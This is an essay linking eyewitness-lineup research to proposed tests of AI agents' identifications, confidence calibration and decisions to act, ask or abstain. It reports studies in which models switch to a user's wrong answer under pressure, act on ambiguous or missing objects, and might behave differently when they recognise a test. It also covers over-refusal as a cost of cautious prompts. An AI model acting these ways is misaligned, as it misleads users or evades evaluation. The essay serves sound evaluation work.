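Witnesses often assume that police hold a lineup only after catching the culprit. In a 1981 experiment that Kovera describes, Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism during a lecture to about 350 students, then asked 100 of them to identify the vandal from a live lineup within three days. Half heard biased instructions, which implied that he was in the lineup, and the rest heard that he might not be. When he was absent, 78% of the first group picked someone, compared with 33% of the second. If he was absent for half of each group, each percentage comes from only about 25 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But in 1997 Nancy Steblay combined 22 studies with nearly 2,600 participants and also found more mistaken picks after biased instructions.

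The warning makes witnesses demand a stronger match before choosing, so they also reject some weak matches that are correct. Carlson and colleagues cite work by Steven Clark showing that lineup reforms, including this warning, tend to reduce correct identifications as well as false ones. The warning is still worth giving because police have other ways to investigate a culprit the witness fails to pick, while an innocent person may have no way to disprove a mistaken identification.

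A warning that the culprit may not be in the lineup can also come too late. The security contractor who picked Williams heard this warning, but she already knew that face recognition had found a suspect. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that the warning was less effective when witnesses had already heard a suggestion that the culprit was present. The earlier suggestion also made witnesses more confident, even when they were wrong.

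Researchers once advised police to tell witnesses that the culprit's appearance might have changed since the crime. This gave witnesses a reason to excuse a poor match. According to *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, later studies found that the instruction increased false identifications without increasing correct ones, and the 2020 recommendations left it out.

Blind administration means that the officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is. An officer who does know may pause, lean forward or look at one photograph for longer, and a witness who wants to help may follow the cue. In-Mind's *Would you recognize the perpetrator?* cites experiments in which witnesses made more false identifications when the administrator knew who the suspect was. The witnesses didn't notice the influence, so asking them afterwards whether anyone had steered them would not be an adequate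 check.

In Williams's case, the lead detective knew which photograph showed the suspect. He had a colleague run the lineup but stayed in the room. A small police force may have no officer who doesn't know who the suspect is. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* quotes New Jersey's jury instructions, which describe a fallback in which the officer cannot see the photographs while the witness looks at them.

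### What praise does to a witness's confidence

In 1998 Wells and Amy Bradfield tested what happens when someone tells a witness that their choice was right. Participants watched a security video and tried to pick the gunman from photographs that didn't include him. They all picked someone, so they were all wrong. The researchers then told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect," told others that the suspect was a different person, and told a third group nothing.

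The witnesses who received praise remembered being more certain when they chose, although neither the video nor their choice had changed. They also reported a better view of the gunman and a clearer memory of his face. Meta-analyses in 2006 and 2014 found the same effect across many experiments. According to the National Academies, even a vague "Nice work!" can distort a witness's confidence.

A casual remark can inflate a witness's confidence and also their answers about how good their view was and how closely they paid attention. This does more damage than a false confidence rating alone, because courts ask those questions to check the witness's confidence.

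Praising witnesses for picking the suspect could make their confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy. In Ayala and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw all six faces together picked a guilty suspect 895 times and an innocent one an estimated 94 times. Only nine of the innocent picks were highly confident. If an officer had praised every witness who picked the suspect, and all of them had become highly confident, ten times as many innocent suspects would have faced a highly confident witness. The accuracy of highly confident identifications would have fallen from 98% to about 90%, or from 96% to 84% if 35% of suspects were guilty. This is the worst case, because real feedback will not make every hesitant witness highly confident.

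The recommended protection is to record the witness's confidence in their own words immediately after the choice. A blind administrator also helps, because someone who doesn't know who the suspect is cannot tell the witness whether they chose correctly. In the Courtney case, the victim first said that Courtney's photograph was "most similar", that she was "not sure", and that her confidence was 60%. That statement gave the jury a better measure of her memory than her testimony at trial, when she was sure and said she would never forget his face.

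Video preserves that statement, along with who was in the room and what they said. It also shows how long the witness took to choose, which Carlson and colleagues found useful to combine with confidence in their 2025 response-time experiments. The contractor in Williams's case took seven minutes. Officers may still give hints while being recorded, but a court can find those hints in the video.

### Why a second test is weaker than the first

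If a witness doesn't recognise an innocent suspect's photograph and police show it again a month later, the witness may mistake familiarity from the first viewing for a memory of the crime. Psychologists call this transference. A witness who picked the suspect the first time may repeat the choice to stay consistent.

Signal detection theory shows why this is dangerous even if the added familiarity is slight. Suppose the match between a stranger's face and the witness's memory averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the witness needs a match of 1.4 to say yes and 2.5 to be certain. These thresholds are close to those Wixted and Mickes estimated for Ayala's participants. A witness who judges one innocent face alone will then say yes 8% of the time and be certain 0.6% of the time. If an earlier viewing adds 0.7 to the match (an invented figure), those rates rise to 24% and 3.6%. Mistaken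 identifications become three times as common, and those made with certainty about six times as common.

*The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found that repeating the whole lineup made witnesses more likely to choose a suspect, however long the delay, even though the fillers became familiar too. Confidence remained a good guide to accuracy, but that may not hold when police repeat only the suspect's face, because then only the suspect becomes more familiar.

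The 2020 recommendations therefore advise police to test the same witness on the same suspect only once. A carefully run second test cannot correct a biased first one, because the witness has already seen the suspect's face. Courts also need to know about earlier viewings that police did not arrange, such as a search through social media.

### All the faces at once, or one at a time?

A simultaneous lineup shows all the faces together, and a sequential one shows them one after another. Rod Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential version in 1985 because they worried about relative judgement, in which a witness who sees six faces together may pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even if none is a good match. Seeing one face at a time should push the witness to compare each one with their memory of the culprit instead.

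Early experiments seemed to favor sequential lineups because they produced a higher diagnosticity ratio, which is the rate of correct suspect identifications divided by the rate of false ones. But this ratio can rise simply because witnesses become more cautious. Suppose a witness judges a single face with $d'=2$. With a criterion of 1, the witness identifies 84% of guilty suspects and 16% of innocent ones, a ratio of about 5. If the witness's memory stays the same but the criterion rises to 2, the figures are 50% and 2.3%, a ratio of about 22.

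Measures that separate how well witnesses remember from how cautiously they choose have favoured simultaneous lineups. Wixted and Mickes report the comparisons from Houston and from Ayala and colleagues' experiment. The percentages in this table were calculated by dividing their published counts.

| Measure | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| $d'$, Houston (estimated) | 2.93 | 2.03 |
| $d'$, Ayala and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.69 |
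| Ayala: witness picked the culprit when present | 64% | 56% |
| Ayala: witness picked an innocent suspect (estimated) | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Houston: "positive" picks of the suspect | 49 of 187 lineups (26%) | 22 of 161 lineups (14%) |

In Ayala's experiment, simultaneous lineups produced about eight more correct identifications per 100 lineups that contained the culprit, with almost no difference in the risk to innocent suspects. The Houston difference is larger but less certain, because it depends on a fitted model and only 348 lineups ($p=0.025$). Feature detection could explain both results, because a witness who sees the faces one at a time cannot easily tell which features they all share.

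Neither study found that sequential lineups reduce false identifications, although supporters, including Steblay, have argued that they do. If they do, a police force might reasonably accept fewer correct identifications in exchange. But if they only make witnesses more cautious, a force could get the same benefit by using simultaneous lineups and acting only on confident picks.

Their stronger reply is that the two studies tested a different version of the sequential lineup. In many laboratory experiments, the lineup ends as soon as the witness picks someone. In Houston and in Ayala's experiment, witnesses saw all six faces even if they had already chosen one, so they could compare them and change their minds. The results therefore don't settle whether the original version, which stops at the first choice, protects innocent suspects, but they do apply to most police practice because, according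 to Wixted and Mickes, officers typically show all the faces.

*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* describes a large field study that found only minimal differences between simultaneous and sequential lineups when police followed the other recommended procedures. The National Academies' review of more than 20 years of studies found a small but consistent advantage for simultaneous lineups. Wixted and Mickes add that some experiments find no difference in discriminability (how well witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones), but every significant difference has favoured simultaneous lineups.

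The evidence now leans towards simultaneous lineups, but their advantage is modest. Police practice does not yet reflect this evidence. A survey published by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, found that 61% of police agencies used sequential photo lineups, 24% used simultaneous ones and 13% allowed either. The International Association of Chiefs of Police accepts both methods in its guidance, *Eyewitness Identification*.

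### When police show the witness one person

In a showup, police typically detain someone near the scene soon after a crime and bring the witness to look. It is quick, the witness's memory is fresh, and an innocent person can go free within minutes. But there are no fillers, the known-innocent people in a lineup, so a witness who guesses can't pick one of them instead of the suspect and show police the mistake. Seeing the suspect detained also suggests to the witness that police think they have the right person. The 2020 recommendations are to avoid showups when possible, but more than 60% of US agencies still use them.

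Mickes and colleagues tested live showups with 229 visitors to a science festival in Bristol. Each visitor watched an actor from 12 feet away for ten seconds. About five minutes later, they saw either the same actor in different clothes or a different actor of the same sex and race. The researchers warned visitors that this person might be someone new.

Visitors recognised the original actor 86% of the time and mistook the other actor for the original only 6% of the time, giving a $d'$ of 2.58. All 72 "definitely" identifications were right, compared with 81% of the more hesitant ones. Definite rejections were also right more often than hesitant ones (92% compared with 63%). Lineup studies usually find a weaker link between confidence and accuracy for rejections. The link may be stronger here because visitors had only one face to reject and could be sure about it.

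These visitors had an easy task, with a good view and a short delay, and nobody presented the actor as a suspect. Staging could matter a lot, as an earlier live experiment by Eisen and colleagues shows. Their suspects stood beside a police officer with their hands positioned as if handcuffed, and half of the false identifications were highly confident, compared with 27% in live laboratory showups. The Bristol experiment shows that witnesses can judge one person accurately in good conditions, but not that they can do so when the person appears to be under arrest.

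Mickes and colleagues also studied 153 real showups in Denver, Colorado, and Hartford, Connecticut. Nobody knew for certain who was guilty, so two retired prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence in each case. More confident identifications tended to go with stronger evidence. This result is encouraging but indirect, because the evidence against an innocent person can look strong. The rating scale also includes a category for identification information, which would make the comparison partly circular unless the raters ignored it.

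Both studies suggest that when police must use a showup, they should warn the witness that the person may be innocent and immediately record the witness's confidence. In Denver, officers read the instructions from a card. Nationally, the share of agencies that collect confidence statements at showups has fallen from 85% in 2013 to 72% in the National Institute of Justice survey.

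## How could an agent's identifications be tested like a witness's?

Researchers can test an agent much as careful police test a witness. They show it several candidates, leave out the right one half the time, and record its choice and confidence before anyone reacts to the answer. Published benchmarks already contain most parts of this test, but combining them this way is a proposal, so nobody yet knows how well the results would predict an agent's mistakes in actual use.

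### Building the trials

To test a robot that has to find one particular medicine bottle, the tester gives it a photograph of the bottle and a view of six bottles on a shelf, and asks which of them, if any, is the one in the photograph. Each trial is paired with another that is identical except that a different bottle replaces the target. The trials without the target reveal agents that always pick something.

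Many models identify an object even when nothing in the picture fits the description. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on finding objects in pictures from written descriptions, and the best model got only 45.1% of the 1,005 trials right. In 201 of those trials, nothing in the picture fitted the description, and most models scored 0% on these with their reasoning mode switched off. Fine-tuning one model on data that included absent objects raised its score on the no-target trials from 0% to 27.9%. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) also reports that models draw boxes for objects that are not there.

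Li and colleagues created their no-target trials by putting a subtle mistake into the description. A robot also has to notice when the description is right but the object is gone, so the proposed test changes what is on the shelf instead. This is closer to the lineups that Argueta and colleagues showed to students, which kept the same five fillers and changed only the sixth face.

All six bottles should fit the spoken instruction equally well, so that the agent needs the photograph to tell them apart. If the instruction is "the brown bottle with the white cap", every bottle should be brown with a white cap. Existing benchmarks partly meet this requirement. Pictures in *GroundingME* typically contain about seven objects of the same kind. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) introduces MIMO-Bench, with 3,402 questions about crowded scenes of similar objects, and models did better when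 the researchers greyed out or painted over the distractors. But in both benchmarks the instruction is meant to single out the target, so the other objects match its category but not the whole instruction.

The tester can check for fairness by running the agent without the photograph, in which case it should pick the target about one time in six. If it picks the target more often, something in the wording or layout is revealing the answer. Manley, Chan and Wells (2022), in *Improving face identification of mask-wearing individuals*, piloted their fillers on 156 people and dropped the faces that people chose most and least often. They also shuffled the faces' positions for every participant, which a tester should do for an agent too.

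One of the wrong bottles should be a close look-alike, found by searching a large gallery for the best wrong match, and it should appear in both twins. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) describes six-person lineups for face recognition software in which all five decoys were the most similar faces available, but the right person was always present. Using one look-alike among ordinary fillers reveals more about the cause of an error than using five, because the agent's wrong picks will cluster on the look-alike if resemblance misleads it and spread across the wrong bottles if it is guessing.

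### Asking the question and recording the answer

The prompt should state that the target may be absent and give no hint about which candidate it is. Even a casual hint can affect the answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) took image questions that five models had answered correctly and asked them again with a user's wrong answer in the prompt. The models adopted the wrong answer in 31% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, when the user simply stated it, and in 10% to 53% when the user stressed how sure they were. *PENDULUM* (2025) also tests whether models agree with a user against the evidence of the image.

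Hints can also come from the test software. A file named "target_3" could reveal the answer, as an officer who knows which person is the suspect might. The tester should use neutral file names and random positions, and keep the answer key away from any program that communicates with the agent.

The agent should give its choice and its confidence in the same reply, before a user, a tool or another agent responds. Manley and colleagues collected confidence immediately after the choice, on a 0–100 scale. When a participant rejected a lineup, the researchers showed it again in a new order and asked which face was closest. A tester can put that second question to an agent in a separate session. If the agent now picks the target, it could detect the resemblance but required a stronger match before choosing. If it picks a filler, it probably could not find the target.

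Testers should then run each pair of trials at several levels of darkness or blur, down to images with nothing useful in them, using the same threshold for high confidence throughout.

Finally, the tester records the agent's actions as well as its answers, since an agent might report 60% confidence and still throw the bottle away. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested language-model agents on shopping and household tasks, half of which omitted information the agent needed. Agents reported their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about the request, and Matsnev scored whether they asked for clarification. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* scores whether robot agents hold back. The proposed test would also record such actions, but with a matched lineup of objects.

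### Two agents with the same accuracy

In this invented example, two agents each complete 1,000 trials, 500 with the target and 500 without it. Each agent picks the target 400 times, wrongly picks something else 140 times, correctly answers "none" 400 times and wrongly answers "none" 60 times. Each is therefore 80% accurate. They differ only in how confident they are when wrong. High confidence here means at least 90%.

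| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| High-confidence picks of the target | 300 | 300 |
| High-confidence wrong picks, target present | 2 | 10 |
| High-confidence wrong picks, target absent | 4 (3 of the look-alike) | 50 (45 of the look-alike) |
| High-confidence picks that were right | 98% | 83% |
| Trials with a high-confidence pick | 31% | 36% |
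| AUROC among picks | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| High-confidence picks that would be right if the target were present 10% of the time | 89% | 39% |

If the owner lets the agents act alone when they are highly confident, X makes 6 mistakes in these trials and Y makes 60. A published result that gave only accuracy would make the two look equally safe.

The tester should also plot the confidence-accuracy curve, treating the look-alike as the innocent suspect. At high confidence, X scores $300/303$, or 99%, and Y scores $300/345$, or 87%. These figures can be compared with those for witnesses, but they leave out picks of the other fillers, so the owner should rely on the 98% and 83% in the table.

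The AUROC in the table is based on only two confidence levels, high and lower. Both agents gave high confidence to 75% of their right picks, but X gave it to 4% of its wrong picks and Y to 43%. Testers should report a separate AUROC for "none" answers, since confidence in a rejection may mean something different from confidence in a pick.

The last row reweights the results for a place where the target is usually missing. Let $r$ be the share of target-present trials in which the agent confidently picks the target, $w_P$ the share in which it confidently picks something else, and $w_A$ the share of target-absent trials with any confident pick. At a base rate of $b$, the share of confident picks that are right is

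$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,(r+w_P)+(1-b)\,w_A}$$

For Y, $r$ is 0.60, $w_P$ is 0.02 and $w_A$ is 0.10. When the target is present one time in ten, most of Y's confident picks are wrong.

An agent could do well on all these measures even if its confidence did not depend on the comparison it had just made. In the planted-error test by Yang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was on average 8 points more confident in sound responses than in flawed ones, and calibration training reduced the difference to 6.5 points. A tester could adapt this for identification by adding a false detail to the agent's written comparison, such as a scratch that is not on the bottle.

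### How many trials?

If an agent's high-confidence picks are wrong with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent picks are all right is $(1-p)^n$. For an error rate of 1%, that chance falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298$$

So after 299 high-confidence picks without an error, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. With one error, the tester needs 473 picks to reach the same conclusion, and with two errors, 628. Agent X made 6 errors in 306 picks, so its true error rate could be nearly 4%.

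Only high-confidence picks count, so an agent like X, which makes them in 31% of trials, needs about 1,000 trials to produce 300.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten photographs each of 30 bottles make 300 trials, but if the agent treats all ten photographs of the same bottle alike, they give no more information than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 10%.

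Rare targets require far more trials. Suppose the target is in one of every 100 views, and the agent confidently finds it 60% of the time. For 99% of its confident picks to be right, it can make a confident pick in at most about 6 of every 100,000 views without the target, even if it never picks the wrong object when the target is there. Showing this would take about 49,000 trials without the target, with no confident picks in any of them. A developer could run that many on stored images, but probably not with a physical robot and a shelf.

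### Does a user's agreement raise an agent's confidence?

Praise makes witnesses more certain, even about wrong choices. To test an agent for the same fault, the tester first has it give an answer and its confidence. In half the trials, a user then replies, "Yes, that's the one", whether or not the answer is right. In the other half, the user says something neutral. The agent then gives its confidence again.

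Some increase may be reasonable, because the user may know the bottle. If the user judges picks correctly with probability $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence $c'$:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{a}{1-a}$$

An agent that is 60% confident should become 78% confident when a user who is right 70% of the time agrees with it. To avoid this complication, the tester can tell the agent that the user has never seen the bottle. The user's agreement then provides no evidence, so the agent's confidence should not change.

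Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran a similar test without images. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, agreement raised its confidence about 1.1 times as much as Bayes' rule justified, and disagreement lowered it 2.6 times as much as justified. Without any advice, showing the model its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points.

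Rereading its own answer was a bigger problem for that model than agreement was. A developer who wants an agent to check an identification should therefore hide the first answer from it.

Other text-only studies show confidence moving in different directions. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) urged Llama 3.1 8B to change its answer. Its expected calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions, and it became more overconfident. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), corrective feedback lowered confidence whether or not the item was right. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models to elaborate on their answers, without agreeing or disagreeing with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 3 points, and the other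 two models' hardly changed. This is weak evidence, with only 15 questions per model, but it suggests that a longer conversation does not always inflate confidence.

For models that use images, the closest evidence comes from tests in which a user disagrees with the model. After a model answered correctly, Islam and colleagues had the user assert a wrong answer. Averaged over five kinds of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the wrong answer in 51% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Grok 4.2 in 11%. When the researchers gave models back the reasoning they had produced without pressure, 79% of the switched answers on one set of mathematics questions became correct again. None of these experiments measured whether a vision-language model becomes more confident in an identification after a user agrees with it.

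### When a guess becomes a fact in the agent's notes

An agent that works for hours keeps notes, and its software shortens them to save space. A robot might look at a shelf in poor light and write, "Left bottle may be the old medicine, 60%." If the shortened note contains only "Left bottle is the old medicine", the robot may later throw the bottle away without looking again.

Memory software can remove the uncertainty from text it stores. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks that a person called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote every remark as a plain fact, whereas a simple store kept the original words.

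Kwon then tested how five language models acted on such memories when deciding whether to grant Alice access. Alice was not an administrator. When the memory was a flat statement that she was, the models granted every request that an administrator could make. When the memory read "probably an admin", they granted between 0% and 40% of all requests, depending on the model. Adding an "unverified" tag to the flat statement did not reliably stop them from granting requests. But three models that could also consult a correct staff directory made no wrong grants. A robot could make a similar check by looking at the shelf again.

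Uncertainty is more likely to survive compression when it is stored in a labelled field, though heavy compression still often removes it. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) stored the same claims with their uncertainty either in a labelled field or in brackets after the sentence, then compressed them heavily. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the uncertainty in 30% of the notes with a labelled field and 14% of those with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%, respectively.

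An agent that doesn't keep a record of its uncertainty can also fail to find its mistake. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that an agent whose memory holds a single conclusion has little reason to test the alternatives. Correcting the memory may not be enough, since *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that recognised an updated memory but still let the old one influence their answers.

These memory studies used text. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test with images, which extends a two-turn test from 2024 to six turns. In the third turn, the user mentions something not in the picture, and the next two questions build on it. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 62% on the first turn to 5% on the fifth, and GPT-5's fell from 68% to 49%. Kimi K2.5 stayed at 65%.

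On the sixth turn, the user told the models to look closely at the image again, and all three scored between 72% and 78%. This recovery shows that the models could still use the image after following a false story about it. It does not prove that a second look alone improves accuracy, because the questions changed from turn to turn and an instruction to look again hints that something is wrong.

To combine these ideas in a test for agents, the tester would have an agent make an uncertain identification from a poor image, let its software shorten the notes, and later give it a task that depends on the identification. The tester would record whether the notes still include the uncertainty, whether the agent looks again, and what it does in the task. A second agent should do the same task without notes, so the tester can separate the effect of the notes from the difficulty of the image.

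### Where the comparison with witnesses breaks down

An agent's reference photograph doesn't fade as a witness's memory does, so the advice to interview a witness quickly has no direct equivalent. Tests still need target-absent trials, fair fillers and look-alikes, because two different objects can match closely even in perfect photographs. An agent that has kept only a written description of the bottle is more like a witness, since it can no longer check details the description left out.

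Police should test a witness on a suspect only once, because the first test changes the witness's memory. A tester can run an agent on the same trial many times in separate sessions, as long as nothing carries over between them. This allows experiments that are impossible with people, such as giving the same agent the same choice with and without a user's praise. Within one session, testers should still test an agent only once on each person or object, because seeing an earlier answer can affect the next one. If the test images appear online, later models may train on them, so testers need to keep some photographs private and replace them regularly.

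Every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses, so an odd mistake that would affect only one case if a witness made it can recur wherever the model is used. Suppose a pharmacy robot identifies 99% of packages correctly but always confuses one particular pair. Its average looks excellent, yet every pharmacy that uses the robot and stocks that pair will have the same problem. Testers should therefore draw trials from many different objects and report the worst pairs as well as the average. Once developers have fixed an error, they can update every copy, but they then have to repeat the test because the update may have introduced new errors.

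A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Six neat photographs and a warning that the target may be absent look much like a test, so an agent might be more careful with them than when it looks for an object in a kitchen. Testers can hide some trials in ordinary work, for example by removing the target from a real shelf without telling the agent, and compare the agent's confidence in those trials with its confidence in the open test.

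The Houston estimate inferred hidden mistakes from picks of fillers known to be innocent, and the same method could help measure an agent's errors in actual use. An operator could add known wrong entries to the agent's gallery and count how often the agent confidently picks them. If the agent is as likely to pick a known wrong entry as any other wrong entry, the operator can use the count to estimate the mistakes they cannot see. As in the Notre Dame lineups, the estimate will be too low if the agent found its match by searching a large gallery.

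## When should an agent act, look again, ask or stop?

An agent should act on an identification only if the identification is likely enough to be right, given the harm a mistake would do. A robot that lifts the wrong bottle to read its label loses a few seconds, so it can act on a guess. But it should be nearly certain it has the right bottle before it throws away somebody's heart tablets. If it is less sure, moving the camera or asking a question may be better than acting or giving up.

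### The threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the chance that the identification is right, $B$ the benefit of acting if it is right, and $L$ the harm if it is wrong. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth on average $pB-(1-p)L$. This is positive when

$$p>\frac{L}{L+B}$$

Suppose the robot puts a bottle in front of its owner, who can hand it back if it is the wrong one. If a mistake is a quarter as bad as a success is good, the threshold is $0.25/1.25$, or 20%. If the robot is instead about to throw the bottle away, and losing the heart tablets would be 99 times as bad as clearing out the old medicine would be good, the threshold is $99/100$, or 99%. A robot that is 70% sure of the left bottle should hand it over but should not throw it out.

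Harm that the action would prevent counts towards $B$, so a car should brake for a possible pedestrian even when its confidence is low.

The rule works only if $p$ is well calibrated, and a model's own confidence often is not. To estimate $L$, the agent also has to predict what its action will do. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only five explicitly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions.

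### What a question is worth

Suppose a question costs $c$ in time and annoyance, and the person's answer always identifies the right bottle. Asking is then worth $B-c$. It beats acting at once when

$$p<1-\frac{c}{B+L}$$

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, gave their robot's planner 5 points for grasping a right object and subtracted 5 for grasping a wrong one and 2 for asking a question. If the robot couldn't ask, grasping would gain points on average only when it was more than 50% sure. If one question would reliably identify the right object, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 80% sure. At 70% confidence, grasping immediately earns 2 points on average, while asking first earns 3.

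Asking "Is it this one?" can prevent a mistake, but it is worth less than asking which bottle is right, because after a "no" the robot still does not know. If the robot gives up after a "no", the question is worth $pB-c$. With the same points, asking is worthwhile only when confidence is between 40% and 60%.

By the same reasoning, an agent should look again only if the result could change what it does. Another look from almost the same position adds little information, but an agent can easily treat it as new evidence. If the agent starts from even odds and combines three independent views that would each give 90% confidence on their own, the odds become 729 to 1, or 99.9% confidence, which is enough to throw the bottle away. If the three images are nearly identical, its confidence should stay near 90%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this double counting by averaging the old and new estimates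 after each physical action instead of multiplying the evidence.

### Models that go ahead anyway

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* introduced the RoboAbstention benchmark in May 2026. The benchmark contains 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, each paired with a photograph from one of five robotics datasets. Some instructions name an object that is missing, some could refer to several objects, and some are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Each model, acting as the robot's planner, wrote what it would do, and GPT-5.4 Mini classified each reply as acting or abstaining. Its labels matched human judgements on 97.5% of a sample of 200 replies.

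| Model | Abstained, all instructions | Several objects fitted | Object missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 6.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 2.4% | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 3.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 1.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 1.4% | 23.2% |
| Average | 20.5% | 2.6% | 41.3% |

Models detected missing objects far more often than they detected ambiguous instructions, which fitted several objects. GPT-5.4 never abstained on the 420 ambiguous instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did worse overall than three general models.

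Some of those guesses may have been reasonable. One benchmark template produces instructions such as "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls. If either bowl would do, asking wastes the owner's time. The benchmark does not account for how much harm a mistake would cause, so its scores cannot distinguish a harmless guess about bowls from a dangerous one about medicine.

GPT-5.4 Mini also sorted GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the most common type, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked arbitrarily among several targets that fit. In another 702 cases it treated an uncertain object as confirmed, in 430 it invented a target, and in 90 it substituted a look-alike, such as a toy apple for a real one.

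Another 287 "failures" were plans to search for a missing object and pick it up once found. This might be the right plan, provided the robot stops if the search finds nothing. The judge was told to count a reply as abstaining if it only proposed a search, but as acting if it went on to complete the task.

More reasoning lowered abstention overall. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning, 14.8% with low effort, 11.6% with medium and 9.8% with high. Abstentions fell mainly on instructions that referred to missing objects or were vague, such as "move that over there". When several objects fitted the description, abstentions rose, but only from two to seven out of 420.

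### Does telling a model to hold back solve the problem?

On a sample of 1,000 instructions, a prompt that listed when to abstain raised abstention from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. Both models could evidently recognise many of the problems once the prompt listed them.

However, a model that refused every instruction would score 100% on this benchmark. The prompt with examples includes one valid instruction, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* does not test how often the models refuse valid instructions, either in its main experiments or in its appendix. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 instructions in a home are faulty, and a cautious prompt makes the robot refuse 90% of those and 10% of the valid ones. The robot would refuse 45 faulty instructions and 95 valid ones, and its owner might soon remove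 the cautious prompt.

Matsnev's tests penalise needless questions, because half the tasks include all the details the agent needs. For purchases in a simulated online shop, Matsnev created the incomplete requests by removing details such as "black" or "leather". The agent rated how incomplete each request was, from 0 to 1, and had to ask for clarification if its rating was 0.5 or above.

| Model and task | Incomplete requests on which it asked | Requests it asked about that were incomplete |
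|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, shopping | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 11% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7, household chores | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1, household chores | 48% | 94% |

Only 27% of the shopping requests that GPT-5.1 asked about were incomplete, compared with about half if it had asked at random. Yet it rarely asked needlessly about household chores. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that asks good questions in one setting will do so in another.

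In all five models, agents that rated the request separately were better at deciding when to ask than agents that rated only their next action. But they completed slightly fewer tasks, averaging 27.0% across five benchmarks compared with 28.6%. Matsnev argues that deciding whether to ask used up reasoning that the task needed. With about 2,500 runs per method, the difference in task completion could also be due to chance.

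Matsnev's simulated user always supplied every missing detail, which real users may not do. The agents also worked from text, so the results concern uncertainty about what the user wants, not about what a camera shows.

### Asking about a set of candidates

Conformal prediction gives a robot a rule for when to ask. The robot keeps every candidate that is plausible enough, acts if there is only one, and asks if there are more. In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied this rule in KnowNo, a system for robots that take their plans from a language model.

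A developer starts with, say, 19 tasks whose right answers are known. In each task, the robot's model has given every bottle a score between 0 and 1. The developer takes the right bottle's score from each task and sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest. To keep the right bottle in the set at least 90% of the time, the developer uses the second-lowest score as the threshold. If a new task is like the old ones, the right bottle's score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions among the old scores, and only two of those positions are below the threshold.

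Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.20. On a new shelf, the left bottle scores 0.55, the middle one 0.30 and the right one 0.10. The set contains the left and middle bottles, so the robot asks which of those two the owner means. If the scores were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the set would contain only the left bottle, and the robot would pick it up.

The 90% applies to all tasks together, including those in which the robot asks, so the robot may be right less often when it acts alone. If it acts alone in 60 tasks out of 100, all ten misses could be among those 60, and only 83% of its actions would be right. To guarantee that 99% of those actions are right in this example, the developer would have to limit misses to 0.6% of all tasks, which takes at least 166 calibration tasks instead of 19.

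The guarantee also depends on the new tasks being like the calibration tasks. If the calibration tasks took place in daylight and the new ones are at night, the right bottle may score below 0.20 far more than 10% of the time. And if the right bottle was on the shelf in every calibration task, the guarantee doesn't cover tasks where it is missing. A look-alike could then be the only candidate left in the set, and the robot would act on it.

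Conformal prediction cannot make up for scores that contain little information. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of KnowNo that used a vision-language model's stated confidence, whereas the original used internal scores. The model gave many objects a confidence of zero, so the software often filled the remaining places in the set at random. This version found little more of what the user wanted than a robot that asked about objects at random.

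### Estimating a closed model's confidence from its record

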